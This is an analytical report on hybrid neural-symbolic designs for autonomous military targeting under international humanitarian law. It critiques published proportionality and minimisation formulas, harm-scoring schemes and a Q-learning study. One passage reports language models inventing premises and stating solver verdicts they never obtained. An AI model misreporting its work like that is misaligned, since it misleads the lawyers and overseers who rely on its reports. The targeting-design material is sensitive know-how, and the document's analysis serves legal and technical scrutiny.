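| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost little or no reward on some tasks and did better at landing the spacecraft, but they lost 44% of the reward on the running robot and 54% on the walking robot. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) gives one reason for such losses: a small tree uses its limited capacity ineffectively when it has to imitate a complex policy.

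Engineers can prove things about the tree. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong in which the paddle only has to keep the ball in play. The tree scored perfectly in testing. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, to look for a starting position from which the paddle would miss. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, and the solver proved that no such position remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

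Copying introduced this fault, which the original network did not have. But nobody could tell whether the network had other faults, while the repaired tree was proven to have none of this kind. Like a shield, the proof relies on a model of the environment. In the simplified game, nothing slows the ball down and it bounces perfectly. The researchers had no model of how the ball and the opponent move in the real Pong, so they could not prove that the tree never loses there.

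Such trees are easier to read for a single decision than as a whole. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 questions for each agent, at most 15 of which apply to any one decision. An investigator could follow those 15 to get a complete and faithful explanation of that decision. Reading all 1,800 to foresee what the agent will do is much harder. Similarly, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER's trees always yield the rules behind an action but can be too deep for people to work through. Formulas may be easier to read. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) argues that people find even a tree with five splits harder to follow than a compact formula, because they have to trace each path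 separately.

These explanations are faithful only if the tree makes the decisions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the tree only as a stand-in to describe how the agent behaves, so Rudin's objection to explanations made afterwards applies in full.

Distillation also works best on inputs that already have a clear meaning. The Pong tree received the positions and movements of the ball and the paddle, not the image on the screen. A drone would still need an opaque network to turn camera images into inputs like these. Once engineers have finalized the tree, it can adapt only through the questions it already contains. When conditions change, they have to retrain the network, distil it again and repeat the proofs.

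### Logic directs the learned components

A symbolic planner works from a list of skills that learned networks carry out. People specify what must be true before each skill starts and what will be true when it ends. For example, a drone can start following a vehicle only if the vehicle is in its camera's view. To reach a goal, the planner searches for a sequence in which each skill creates the conditions for the next.

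The planner can guarantee that the steps fit together, but the plan succeeds only if each skill works as described. In a hypothetical plan with five skills that each work 95% of the time, independently of one another, the whole plan works about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The networks can adapt to wind or changing light within a skill, and the planner can search for another plan if a skill fails, but it can use only the skills it has been given. The plan explains why the drone started following the vehicle when it did, but not how the drone recognised or followed it.

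Planners, monitors and solvers all need rules in a formal language, which few military lawyers can write. A language model could translate the rules from ordinary sentences, a process researchers call autoformalisation. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes solvers as reliable and explainable but dependent on precise logical input. In its method, a language model turns written rules, facts and a question into formulas, and a solver works out whether the answer follows.

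Take the rule "no hospital may be attacked" and a report that building 12 is a hospital. A correct translation would be:

- for every *x*: if Hospital(*x*), then not MayAttack(*x*)
- Hospital(building 12)

From these two lines, a solver can prove that nobody may attack building 12. If the model writes "Hospitals" in the second line, the solver treats it as unrelated to the name in the first line and can no longer prove the ban. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the same kind of mismatch, "like" and "likes", as an example of a common translation error. Other common errors are missing parentheses, invented premises and the loss of "for every". Any of these can make the solver give the wrong verdict, even though its reasoning is correct.

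The consequences depend on what the system does when the solver proves nothing. If it may attack whatever the rules do not forbid, the misspelt hospital loses its protection, but if it may attack only what the rules expressly permit, it holds fire. The second arrangement is safer for civilians, though an invented premise could still lead it to permit an attack wrongly.

Published success rates for translation vary widely with the task and the model. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes an early test in which Codex, an OpenAI model now several generations old, correctly translated 25.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), newer models were tested on translating the contents of a logic textbook. They did best on the chapters about propositional and first-order logic, but in one part of the tests every model's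 success rate fell below 10%. Adding irrelevant material consistently made the results worse.

A translation can also be valid code and still mean the wrong thing. The software reports a missing parenthesis, but it cannot detect that a rule lacks an exception. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore measures separately how often the translated program runs and how often the programs that run give the right answer. The textbook study found that tools and several attempts helped models produce code that compiled, but did not make more of the translations correct.

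*Know Your Limits* (2026) tests this approach on legal reasoning. When translating, the models added assumptions that the source text did not support, for instance about harm. They also reported definite verdicts without running the solver, when the solver would have found that the text did not settle the question. This happened in 15.3% of cases for the best model and 52.5% for the worst, or 28.6% for the worst if invalid inputs are excluded. These figures measure false reports of the solver's verdict, not translation errors. Engineers can prevent these false reports by having ordinary software run the solver and record its output.

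Translation errors are harder to prevent. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) states that no automated system can verify a translation with high certainty, and that a plausible but wrong formula can take an expert some time to detect. A partial check is to have a second model translate the formula back into ordinary language and a third compare the result with the original. But if all three models misread an exception in the same way, the check will miss the error.

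These studies cover mathematics, logic and legal texts, and it is not known how often models would mistranslate rules of engagement. The risk also depends on when the model does the translating. Rules of engagement change fairly slowly, so lawyers and engineers could check each formula before an attack and test it on cases whose answers they know. The language model would then have no role during the attack. Intelligence reports, however, arrive all the time, and a system that translated each one as it arrived would leave people little time to catch errors such as a misspelt "hospital".

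The solver can list the rules and facts that led to its verdict, and if the translation is correct, this list explains the verdict clearly enough for a lawyer. The proof looks just as orderly when the translation is wrong, so an investigator has to compare the formulas with the original sentences, and the record must contain both.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Input and output | Guarantee | What stays adaptable | What an explanation covers |
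|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception feeds rules | Sensor data → probabilities → decision | The decision follows from the rules, if the probabilities are right | Recognition of new objects; engineers can edit the rules separately | The step from probabilities to decision |
| Rules check actions | Proposed action and facts → same action, a safer one or none | No action breaks a rule, if the facts and the model of the world are right | The network's choices within the rules | Why the monitor blocked an action |
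| Rules shape training | Examples and a rule → trained network | None for any single output | Everything the network does | Nothing at run time; people can test outputs against the rule |
| Readable copy | Trained network → tree or formula that chooses actions | Properties that a solver has proved, if the model of the world is right | Little until engineers retrain and distil again | The whole choice of action, but not the perception before it |
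| Logic directs learned skills | Goal and list of skills → plan | The steps fit together, if each skill works as described | How each skill is carried out, and the order of the skills | The choice and order of skills |
| Language model translates rules for a solver | Sentences → formulas → verdict | The verdict follows from the formulas, if the translation is right | The range of sentences the system can handle | The step from formulas to verdict |

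## A hybrid targeting framework, step by step

Few published designs follow an attack decision all the way from sensor data to a legal verdict. Kwik and colleagues published one in 2022, the framework with a learned cognitive part and a rule-based reasoning part. The same three researchers revised it in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), adding a missing module and rewriting the formulas. Both versions are hypothetical. The researchers name no weapon that might carry the system and leave open how engineers would make most of its parts. They wanted to work out which functions a machine would need to follow IHL, and which data each function would need.

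Each function has its own module with set inputs and outputs, so a commander could use only some of the modules. A drone might choose the least harmful way to attack a target that people have picked, or a program might advise a staff on proportionality and do nothing else. Several machines could also share the work with soldiers. For example, a reconnaissance drone could supply the data and a squad could carry out the decision. The commander stays legally responsible for the attack no matter how many of the tests a machine runs.

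### From intelligence to expected values

The commander begins by setting goals, which the system stores as minimum scores. One might be a minimum military advantage (MA), and others might cover ground gained or the protection of civilians. The cognitive part then goes through five steps:

1. Options. A module takes the intelligence reports and the general situation and lists the possible decisions. A decision is a full combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery, so attacking one bridge with either of two bombs counts as two decisions.
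2. Distinction. A module removes every decision that aims at people or objects the law protects from attack.
3. Results. A module predicts what could happen after each remaining decision and how likely each result is.
4. Scores. A module gives each result a number for military advantage and a number for its effect on civilians.
5. Expected values. The system multiplies each score by the probability of its result and adds up the products.

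The scores in step 4 don't have to come from a network. Engineers could calculate them with a formula that uses the weapon's characteristics and the numbers of soldiers and civilians nearby, as Zurek and colleagues say current systems do. They could also have people score many example results and train a model to predict how those people would score others. Step 5 is arithmetic, so anyone can check it.

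Suppose the first module lists four attacks, one of them on a school. The distinction module removes that one, which leaves options A, B and C. For A, the prediction module finds two possible results. Assuming for now that advantage and incidental harm (IH) can be scored at all, the numbers might look like this:

| Result of option A | Probability | Military advantage | Incidental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
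| Direct hit | 0.8 | 12 | 1 |
| Near miss | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |

A's expected advantage is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, and its expected harm is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. The tests for proportionality and minimisation use only these two totals.

To save computing time, the 2023 version lets engineers leave out extremely unlikely results. This is risky, because an unlikely result can account for most of the expected harm. If A also had a 1% chance of igniting a fuel store and doing 500 units of harm, its expected harm would rise from 2 to about 7. A cut-off at 2% would remove that result, so A would still appear fairly harmless in the tests.

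The distinction module is also awkwardly placed. The 2022 list of modules did not include one, although the text named distinction among the tests. The 2023 version puts it before the predictions, in the cognitive part, where the authors allow opaque methods. So the most basic legal rule may depend on a component whose workings nobody can inspect. The authors assume that such a module is available, but they acknowledge that building it would require sophisticated recognition and that some tasks, such as recognising when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, are harder than others.

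### Why the authors split the system

The 2022 argument for using opaque methods in the cognitive part was that estimates of advantage and harm are matters of judgement. Zurek and colleagues add an example in which the enemy's high command is meeting in a hotel where civilians are staying. Two reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack it. The legal standard is how a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would value what is at stake. A commander can meet that standard by presenting the expected advantage and the estimated civilian harm, and arguing that the attack was proportionate. Nobody expects the commander to state the exact weight given to each civilian who might be hurt.

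The framework's tests are rule-based because, in the assessment step at the end of the targeting cycle, someone has to justify why the system made a particular decision. With explicit tests, the log can record which options passed, which failed, and the numbers behind each result.

The framework's tests are also fast, because they are short formulas that a computer can evaluate almost at once. Many other rule-based systems for legal reasoning weigh arguments for and against a conclusion, which can take a lot of computing. Speed matters because the system is supposed to keep running. When new intelligence arrives, the cognitive part recalculates the scores, but the rules stay the same. The tests then run again, so the system can drop a decision that is no longer lawful.

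The authors are still not sure where to draw the line between the two parts. They call the scope of transparency "controversial" and want lawyers, ethicists and engineers to discuss it further.

### The 2022 tests

Each remaining option now has an expected advantage and an expected harm. For A, these are the totals from the example above, and the numbers for B and C are equally made up:

| Option | MA | IH | IH/MA |
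|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| B | 50 | 9 | 0.18 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 8.00 |

The proportionality test of Kwik and colleagues declares an option legal if

IH/MA ≤ *p*

where *p* is the most harm per unit of advantage that the law tolerates. The authors give no value for it. If *p* is 1, A and B pass and C fails, which seems right: C would do a lot of harm for almost no advantage. The formula also moves in the right direction, since more harm makes it harder to pass and more advantage makes it easier.

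The minimisation test implements the duty to keep civilian harm as low as feasible. It selects the option with the lowest IH/MA, which here is B, at 0.18 compared with 0.20 for A.

Another test implements Article 57(3), which applies when a commander can choose between several targets that offer a similar advantage. The commander must then choose the one that endangers civilians least. The 2022 formula compares two options, *x* and *y*:

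if MA of *x* ≈ MA of *y* and IH of *x* < IH of *y*, select *x*; otherwise select *y*

The formula works if the advantages are similar. If they are not, its "otherwise" clause selects whichever option comes second, so comparing A with B selects B, and comparing B with A selects A. The Article requires neither choice in such cases, so the formula should allow both options.

The two remaining tests are simpler. The treaty test checks each option's weapon and other details against a list of forbidden ones. It is meant to let the system block its own use if an unlawful weapon has reached the front. The goals test checks each option's expected values against the commander's minimum scores. This test is a matter of military policy, although the 2023 article counts it among five "legal tests". The system then ranks the options that pass all five tests from most to least military advantage.

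The minimisation formula also has a small fault. It requires one option to have a strictly lower ratio than all the others, so if two options tie for the lowest, it selects neither. This would happen with two attacks that would harm no civilians, since both have a ratio of 0. The framework allows the system to skip the harm tests where there are no civilians to harm, but someone would have to program that exception.

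### Whether Article 57 allows the more harmful option

It is odd that a test for minimising harm selects B, which does 9 units of harm, over A, which does 2. Whether the law allows this depends on how the two options differ.

If A and B are attacks on different targets, Article 57 probably allows B. The rule about choosing the less dangerous target covers only targets with "a similar military advantage", and 10 is not similar to 50. But the formula rejects A, the smaller attack, even though the Article allows a commander to choose it just as much, for example because it would hurt fewer people.

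If A and B are two ways of attacking the same target, such as with a small bomb and a large one, the commander must choose the one that keeps civilian harm as low as feasible. Kwik and colleagues note that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. Choosing A would give up four-fifths of the advantage, so B may still be lawful. But suppose the commander only needs to close a road for a day, and an advantage of 8 is enough. A would close the road with less than a quarter of the harm, so choosing it seems feasible. The formula still selects B because it does not include how much advantage the commander needs.

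There is a case for using the ratio if advantages add up. Five attacks like A would then bring an advantage of 50 and do 10 units of harm, while B brings the same advantage with 9, so a commander who needs 50 should choose B. The ratio gives the wrong answer when the extra advantage is of little use. It also sets no upper limit on harm. An attack with an advantage of 500 and harm of 89 has a ratio of 0.178 and would beat both A and B.

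A rule closer to the Article would discard the options that fall short of the commander's goal and then select the least harmful one left. This rule selects A if the goal is an advantage of 8 and B if it is 20. A commander could therefore rule out A in advance by setting the goal at 50, though the log would record who set it and when.

In the 2023 article, Zurek and colleagues also describe minimisation in words as selecting the highest feasible ratio of advantage to harm, so the formula does what they intended. The objection is to their reading of the law.

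### The proportionality formula of 2023

The 2023 version replaces harm with a score for the well-being of civilians, called Civ. In this version, military advantage and civilian well-being are both values that an attack can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree, so a higher score is better for both. Civ is "inversely proportional" to harm. The simplest formula that fits this description is Civ = 1/IH, which gives A a score of 1/2, B 1/9 and C 1/8.

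After the change, the minimisation test selects the option with the highest MA × Civ. This equals MA/IH, so the test still picks the option with the lowest IH/MA. The new formula also accepts ties.

The proportionality test does not survive. As the journal printed it, an option passes if

MA ≤ *p* × Civ

A low advantage should count against an attack, but here it makes passing easier. With *p* = 1, none of the three options passes. With *p* = 10, the results are:

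| Option | MA | Civ | 10 × Civ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.500 | 5.00 | Fails |
| B | 50 | 0.111 | 1.11 | Fails |
| C | 1 | 0.125 | 1.25 | Passes |

Only C passes, the one attack that the 2022 test rejected.

Changing *p* does not solve the problem. Since Civ is 1/IH, the printed condition amounts to MA × IH ≤ *p*. That product is 8 for C, 20 for A and 450 for B, so any limit that permits A also permits C. If C's advantage rose from 1 to 2 and its harm stayed the same, the product would be 16, and at *p* = 10 the attack would become illegal because it had become more useful.

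This looks like a mistake in the formula and is almost certainly not a new view of the law. The same article describes decisions whose harm is excessive relative to their advantage as illegal, and its minimisation formula uses Civ correctly. The abstract of a related position paper, *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices*, also describes the test as a way to exclude attacks that cause excessive collateral damage.

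The article contains other slips. Its list of modules refers to formulas 4 to 10, but the formulas are numbered 1 to 7, which suggests that three earlier ones were removed during editing. One sentence allows "knowledge-driven" methods outside the legal tests, but the argument clearly calls for data-driven ones there.

Still, the mistake is larger than one wrong symbol. Turning ≤ into ≥ gives the right answers for A, B and C, but only by luck. The reversed test would accept A and reject an attack with the same advantage and a quarter of the harm, because that attack's Civ is 2 and 10 × 2 is more than 10. The version that matches the 2022 test is

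MA × Civ ≥ 1/*p*

With *p* = 1, the left side is 5 for A, about 5.6 for B and 0.125 for C, so A and B pass and C fails. Perhaps the direction of the inequality was mixed up when the rule was converted from harm to its inverse.

The conversion also causes a less obvious problem, because the 2023 version scores each result before averaging. A's direct hit does 1 unit of harm and its near miss does 6, so their Civ scores are 1 and about 0.17. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.17, or about 0.83. An attack certain to do 1.2 units of harm would get the same score, although A's expected harm is 2.

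Inverting harm before averaging it makes the worst results count for very little. If the near miss did 600 units of harm instead of 6, A's expected harm would rise from 2 to about 121, but its Civ would only fall from 0.83 to 0.80. The order can also change which attack is selected. If B always does 9 units of harm, MA × Civ is about 8.3 for A and 5.6 for B, and the minimisation test now selects A. Here the error favours the less harmful attack, but it could also favour an attack with a small chance of a massacre. Engineers can avoid the error by averaging harm before inverting it, or by not inverting it at all.

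"Inversely proportional" may mean only that Civ falls as harm rises. A score such as 10 − IH would avoid the problem with averages and, unlike 1/IH, would be defined for an attack that harms nobody. But MA × Civ would no longer match the ratio in the 2022 test. It would be 80 for A and 50 for B, so the minimisation test would select A. The printed proportionality test would also still favour attacks with little advantage.

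Some of the other 2023 formulas have smaller gaps:

- The Article 57(3) test now applies only if two advantages are exactly equal. Expected values that come from many probabilities will almost never be exactly equal, so the test will rarely do anything.
- The treaty test refers to a set of weapon details without specifying which option they belong to. Taken literally, one forbidden weapon anywhere on the list would make every option fail.
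- The treaty test also uses a plain list of forbidden details, but some treaties allow a weapon in certain circumstances and forbid it in others. The authors mention such rules and leave them for later work.

### Tests that run side by side

Human staffs apply the legal tests in a certain order as they move through the targeting cycle. The hybrid framework is instead designed so that the five tests can run in parallel on the same list of options. A final step then keeps the options that pass all five.

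Suppose a treaty forbids the weapon in option B, and the commander's goal is an advantage of at least 5. The table uses the 2022 tests with *p* = 1 and lets options pass the Article 57(3) test when their advantages differ:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57(3) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Proportionality | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Minimisation | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Goals | Passes | Passes | Fails |
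| Treaties | Passes | Fails | Passes |

No option passes every test. B fails because of its weapon, and A fails only because the minimisation test compares it with B, which the commander could never have used. A still meets the military goals and complies with IHL, contrary to Zurek and colleagues' claim that no attack can do both when no decision remains.

The goals test can cause the same failure. Suppose B's weapon is legal, but the commander sets a limit of 5 units of harm, which is stricter than the proportionality test requires. B now fails the goals test but still beats A on minimisation. The system therefore reports that no attack is within the limit, although A would do only 2 units of harm.

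Two legal tests sometimes contradict each other. If B had an advantage of 11 and did 2.1 units of harm, its advantage would be similar to A's, so the Article 57(3) test of 2022 would select A. But B's ratio would be about 0.19, so the minimisation test would select B, and neither option would pass both tests.

The distinction module in the 2023 version avoids this problem because it removes options before the system predicts their results. The attack on the school never gets a score, so it cannot beat a lawful attack. Engineers could treat forbidden weapons the same way. The system would first discard the options that fail the tests for treaties, proportionality and goals, then compare only the rest. With B gone, A would be the only option left and would pass.

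The system is meant to rank the lawful options by advantage, but even with the order changed, the minimisation test leaves only one option unless there is a tie. The ranking would have a purpose if the test compared only ways of attacking the same target. The system could then find the least harmful feasible way to attack each target and rank the targets afterwards. This approach would also be closer to the wording of Article 57.

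An empty list usually protects civilians, because the system does not attack. But it can also endanger them, for example if the attack was meant to stop an enemy battery that was shelling a town. Staff who have often seen the system block lawful attacks may also start to override it, even when it is right.

### The experiment

Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues tested part of the design in *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a six-page paper for the legal informatics conference JURIX. The paper presents a formal model and "an experimental verification" of a system that controls whether a military device complies with IHL. The 2023 article refers readers to work from 2022 for an experimental check of "some of the above tests", and it lists an experiment on how to obtain the scoring functions as future work.

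This evidence is modest because it supports only the claim that software can run tests of this kind. That was never the main doubt, since most of the tests are short comparisons of numbers. Zurek and colleagues say the main difficulty is scoring the options for advantage and harm, which they call the most controversial element of their approach. An experiment on the tests cannot show whether those scores are good.

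Tests may also miss these faults. The parallel design will appear to work if no trial case includes a forbidden weapon with the best ratio, and the misprint in the proportionality rule will go unnoticed if programmers implement the rule as intended. The 2022 paper is therefore right to call for formal and legal verification of the rules as well as experiments.

### What readable rules expose

Anyone can find these faults by hand from the two papers, without the authors' software, data or permission. The formulas take up about a page, and an example with three options and two numbers for each is enough to show that the printed proportionality test ranks the worst attack first.

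An outsider would have to run a network on suitable cases to find the same fault, and armed forces rarely allow that with a targeting system. Kwik and colleagues expect any comparable systems under development to stay confidential. Armed forces can keep rules secret too, so readable rules help only those outside reviewers who get to see them. But a state could show a reviewer a page of formulas without handing over its sensor data or its network.

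Readable rules still need someone to check them. The misprint got past three authors and a journal, probably because a reader who already knows what proportionality means tends to see the correct rule in the formula. Trying out numbers is a better check than reading. Engineers can also have a solver search for cases that break a stated requirement, as Bastani and colleagues did with their Pong tree. Two such requirements would catch the worst faults here:

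- If an option passes the proportionality test, another with at least as much advantage and no more harm must pass too.
- Removing a forbidden option from the list must not change the result for any other option.

The 2023 proportionality formula breaks the first requirement, and the parallel tests break the second.

A solver cannot determine whether the system should choose A or B, because that depends on what Article 57 means. Someone who understands both the law and the formula has to decide, and such people are scarce. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, slides for a talk in Brussels, Kwik (2026) lists the difficulty of translating IHL into concrete specifications as a current problem and notes that many of the people who face its abstract principles lack legal expertise. A programmer who has never read Article 57 could easily approve the minimisation formula, and so could a lawyer who skips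 the mathematics.

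## Whether military advantage and civilian harm can be put into numbers

The worked example used made-up numbers, giving option A a military advantage of 10 and a harm of 2. A real system would have to score every proposed attack, and it would need a value for *p*, the maximum harm allowed per unit of military advantage. People can count dead civilians, but nobody has defined a unit of military advantage, or a unit of harm that covers deaths, injuries and wrecked houses. A program needs numbers for both advantage and harm because its test compares them, although Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that human commanders don't need to express either as a number.

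### A formula or a panel of raters

The scores could come from a formula that people write or from a model trained on human ratings. Suppose engineers choose this formula:

harm = deaths + 0.3 × serious injuries + 0.1 × destroyed homes

If staff expect an attack to kill 4 civilians, seriously injure 10 and destroy 20 homes, with each injury weighted at 0.3 of a death and each home at 0.1, the harm is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Anyone can check the sum, but counting a serious injury as 0.3 of a death is a moral judgement that no measurement could supply. Zurek and colleagues write that all commanders would prefer 5 civilian deaths to 10, which a simple formula can capture. They find it much less clear whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum with all its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside.

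Leaving out weights is also a choice, because this formula then counts a child's death the same as an adult's. *Collateral kids* (Provost and Wijenayake, 2024) argues that harm to a child must have a higher value. Suppose an attack has an advantage of 14 and would probably kill four adults and two children. If every death counts as 1, the harm is 6 and the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.43. If each child counts double, the harm is 8 and the ratio is 0.57. With a limit of 0.5, the higher weight for children changes the attack from lawful to unlawful.

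If a model learns from ratings of example results, nobody has to state a weight. Zurek and colleagues suggest collecting the ratings with a method similar to an existing one for online democratic deliberation. The raters can consider combinations that no formula lists, but the model learns only their scores, not their reasons. If one rater scores the loss of a museum as 2 and another scores it as 8, the model will learn a score near 5, which neither rater thinks is right.

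It also matters who the raters are. Zurek and colleagues accept that such preferences vary from person to person and that culture and religion influence them. Officers from one army would probably rate an attack differently from people who have lived under bombardment. A model trained on officers' ratings learns their army's habits, good or bad, though officers may seem the natural choice because the law refers to a reasonable commander.

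Engineers can partly recover the weights from a trained model. For example, they can replace two adults with two children in the description of a result and see how much the score rises. This shows how much the children's ages added in that case, but the increase may be different in another.

Harm scores are easier to check than scores for military advantage. After an attack, investigators can count the casualties, compare them with the prediction and correct the model. They can also find out whether a bombed bridge stayed closed for three days, but they can't observe whether closing it deserved a score of 14. The only measurable error in a model trained to score military advantage is therefore its disagreement with the raters.

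A commander could also do the scoring and leave only the tests to the system. Zurek and colleagues describe this option, but point out that people still influence automatic scores indirectly, by writing the formula or rating the examples. They leave open whether such influence amounts to human control.

### What the limit means and who sets it

Suppose an ammunition depot stands next to a row of houses. An attack on it would have an advantage of 10 and do 7 units of harm, so the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.7. The system rejects the attack as disproportionate if *p* is 0.5 but treats it as lawful if *p* is 1, even though the depot, the houses and the number of people who would probably die are the same.

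The limit also has no meaning without the scoring scales. If the engineers double every harm score, the depot's ratio becomes 1.4 and the attack fails even when *p* is 1. This has the same effect as halving the limit. A ministry that approves a limit of 1 has therefore settled very little until it also approves the scoring. An engineer who rescaled the harm scores to run from 0 to 100, perhaps only to make a display easier to read, could change which attacks pass without changing the legal test.

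Dividing a harm rating by an advantage rating makes sense only if zero means "none". Suppose raters score both harm and advantage from 1 to 10. An attack that harms nobody and brings only a slight advantage scores 1 for each. Its ratio is 1, so a limit of 0.5 would rule it out. Starting the harm scale at 0 fixes this case. But a ratio also assumes that a harm of 8 is four times as bad as a harm of 2, and people can agree on which of two results is worse without agreeing on how many times worse.

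Kwik and colleagues define *p* but leave its value open, and the Protocol gives no number either. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, commanders have a "fairly broad margin of judgement", which they should exercise with common sense and good faith. A defence ministry could choose a value, or a commander could choose one for each operation. If neither does, the programmer's default will apply. An army could also work out a value from past attacks that its lawyers approved, but this would reproduce the army's mistakes along with its good decisions.

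Two reasonable commanders can disagree about the same attack, so two limits would fit this margin of judgement better than one. A system might pass attacks with a ratio below 0.2, reject those above 2 and refer everything in between to a person. The attack on the depot, at 0.7, would go to the commander. Someone would still have to choose both limits, but they would be easier to defend than a single limit if few reasonable commanders disagreed about attacks outside that range.

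### The 2022 weighting model

In *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers, a team of computer scientists and lawyers, proposed a computational weighting model that compares the incidental harm and the military advantage expected from an attack. They meant it for decision-support systems, so a person would receive the result.

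The framework article of 2023 credits the authors' work from the previous year with a way to build general scores from specific ones. Military advantage, for example, depends on scores for gaining ground and for disrupting the enemy's activity. The simplest way to combine such scores is a weighted average. With made-up numbers, suppose an attack scores 5 for ground and 10 for disruption, and would do 4 units of harm:

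| Weight on ground | Weight on disruption | Military advantage | Harm / advantage | Verdict at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 0.57 | Fails |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.50 | Passes |

Breaking advantage down in this way lets a reviewer see that disruption contributed 4 of the 7 points and ask whether it deserved more. But a weight of 0.4 needs as much justification as the final score did, and here a fairly small change in the weights reverses the verdict.

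The working paper describes the model as preliminary and says that using it raises legal and ethical issues, particularly explainability and the "reasonable commander" standard. A score that a commander had before an attack can affect his legal position. He may have to explain why he ignored a score of 0.57, or he may cite a score of 0.50 in his defence, although the difference between the scores comes from a weight that he did not choose. If courts treated the score as strong evidence, whoever chose the weights would have considerable influence over what counts as reasonable.

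### A program that learned 54 answers

Maathuis, in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, a paper for a 2026 conference, avoids ratios and uses categories. She describes an attack by four features:

- injuries to civilians: low, medium or high
- civilian deaths: low, medium or high
- damage to civilian objects: yes or no
- military advantage: low, medium or high

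These can combine in 54 ways (3 × 3 × 2 × 3). An expert rule labels each combination as proportional or disproportional. A program then has to learn the labels by reinforcement learning, the method used to train the dogfighting agents.

In Q-learning, the kind of reinforcement learning used here, the program keeps a table with two numbers for each combination, one for each verdict. All the numbers start at zero. At every step the program draws a combination at random and usually chooses the verdict with the higher number. One time in ten it picks a verdict at random, so that it doesn't settle too early. It receives a reward of +10 if its verdict matches the expert rule and −10 if not. It then changes the number for the verdict it chose:

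new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation − old value)

Maathuis set α, the size of the adjustment, at 0.1 and γ, the weight on future rewards, at 0.9. On the first step, the number for a correct verdict rises from 0 to 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the number for a wrong one falls to −1. With repetition, the correct verdict for each combination ends up with the higher number.

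The term with γ matters in a dogfight, where a turn now determines where the aircraft will be a moment later. Here the next combination is random whatever the program chooses. On average, the term therefore adds the same amount to both verdicts and doesn't affect which is higher, so the program is only memorising 54 answers.

It learned them within about 100 of its 1,000 training rounds, after which all 54 verdicts were correct, 34 proportional and 20 disproportional. A second version also counted psychological harm as injury. Maathuis tried several settings for it and settled on a smaller α and more random choices. This version took about 200 rounds to get every verdict right, with 32 proportional and 22 disproportional. Including psychological harm therefore changed at least two of the expert rule's verdicts.

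The 100% result shows only that the program recovered a table its designer already had. The rewards came from the expert rule, so the rule needed an answer for every combination before training began. A programmer could have copied those answers directly. The evaluation used the same 54 combinations as the training. If Maathuis had withheld ten of them, both numbers for each of those ten would still have been zero, and the program would have had no basis for choosing. The result therefore doesn't show how such a system would handle a new case.

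Maathuis criticises existing systems for relying on simple thresholds that cannot generalise to new situations, but a table like this one cannot generalise either. She proposes replacing the table with a neural network and training with noisy or incomplete information. A network could at least give an answer for cases outside the table. To check those answers, she would need expert verdicts on cases the network had never seen.

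Someone also has to define "medium" before the program starts. If it covers 5 to 20 deaths, the program gives the same verdict on an attack that would kill 6 civilians as on one that would kill 20, if their other features match. A 21st death could reverse that verdict.

The table has some merit even without the learning. It doesn't need a numerical rate for trading harm against advantage, because each row gives a verdict on one combination. A group of lawyers could read all 54 rows in an afternoon and object to any they thought wrong. They could also check that more advantage never makes an attack unlawful, as it could under the misprinted 2023 formula.

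A Bayesian network, which links uncertain facts by probabilities, could deal with a problem that Maathuis's table leaves to its users. The table requires them to enter "low" or "high" even if they are unsure. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a family is sheltering in the cellar of a command post. A drone then sees children's clothes on a washing line. Such clothes hang outside 60% of houses where a family is sheltering and 10% of the others. The probability that a family is there rises to

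(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

The user now knows that high civilian casualties are more likely than not, and can see which observation changed the estimate. People still have to supply the 60% and the 10%, which may be little more than guesses. The network also estimates only the harm, so the expert rule or the commander is still needed to judge whether that harm would be excessive.

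### The objection to numbers

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, Dorsey (2025) warns against reducing proportionality to a numerical computation. Woodcock, who helped write the 2022 weighting model, found in 2023 that decision-support systems could not make the contextual, qualitative judgements that the proportionality standard requires, according to the Asser Institute (2023).

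Woodcock's finding was about the systems of the time, and software has since become much better at reading and discussing reports. But part of the objection would apply even to a very capable system. The law requires a judgement by a commander who acts in good faith, knows the circumstances and can be held responsible for the result, and nobody has made that judgement if the commander merely approves a score.

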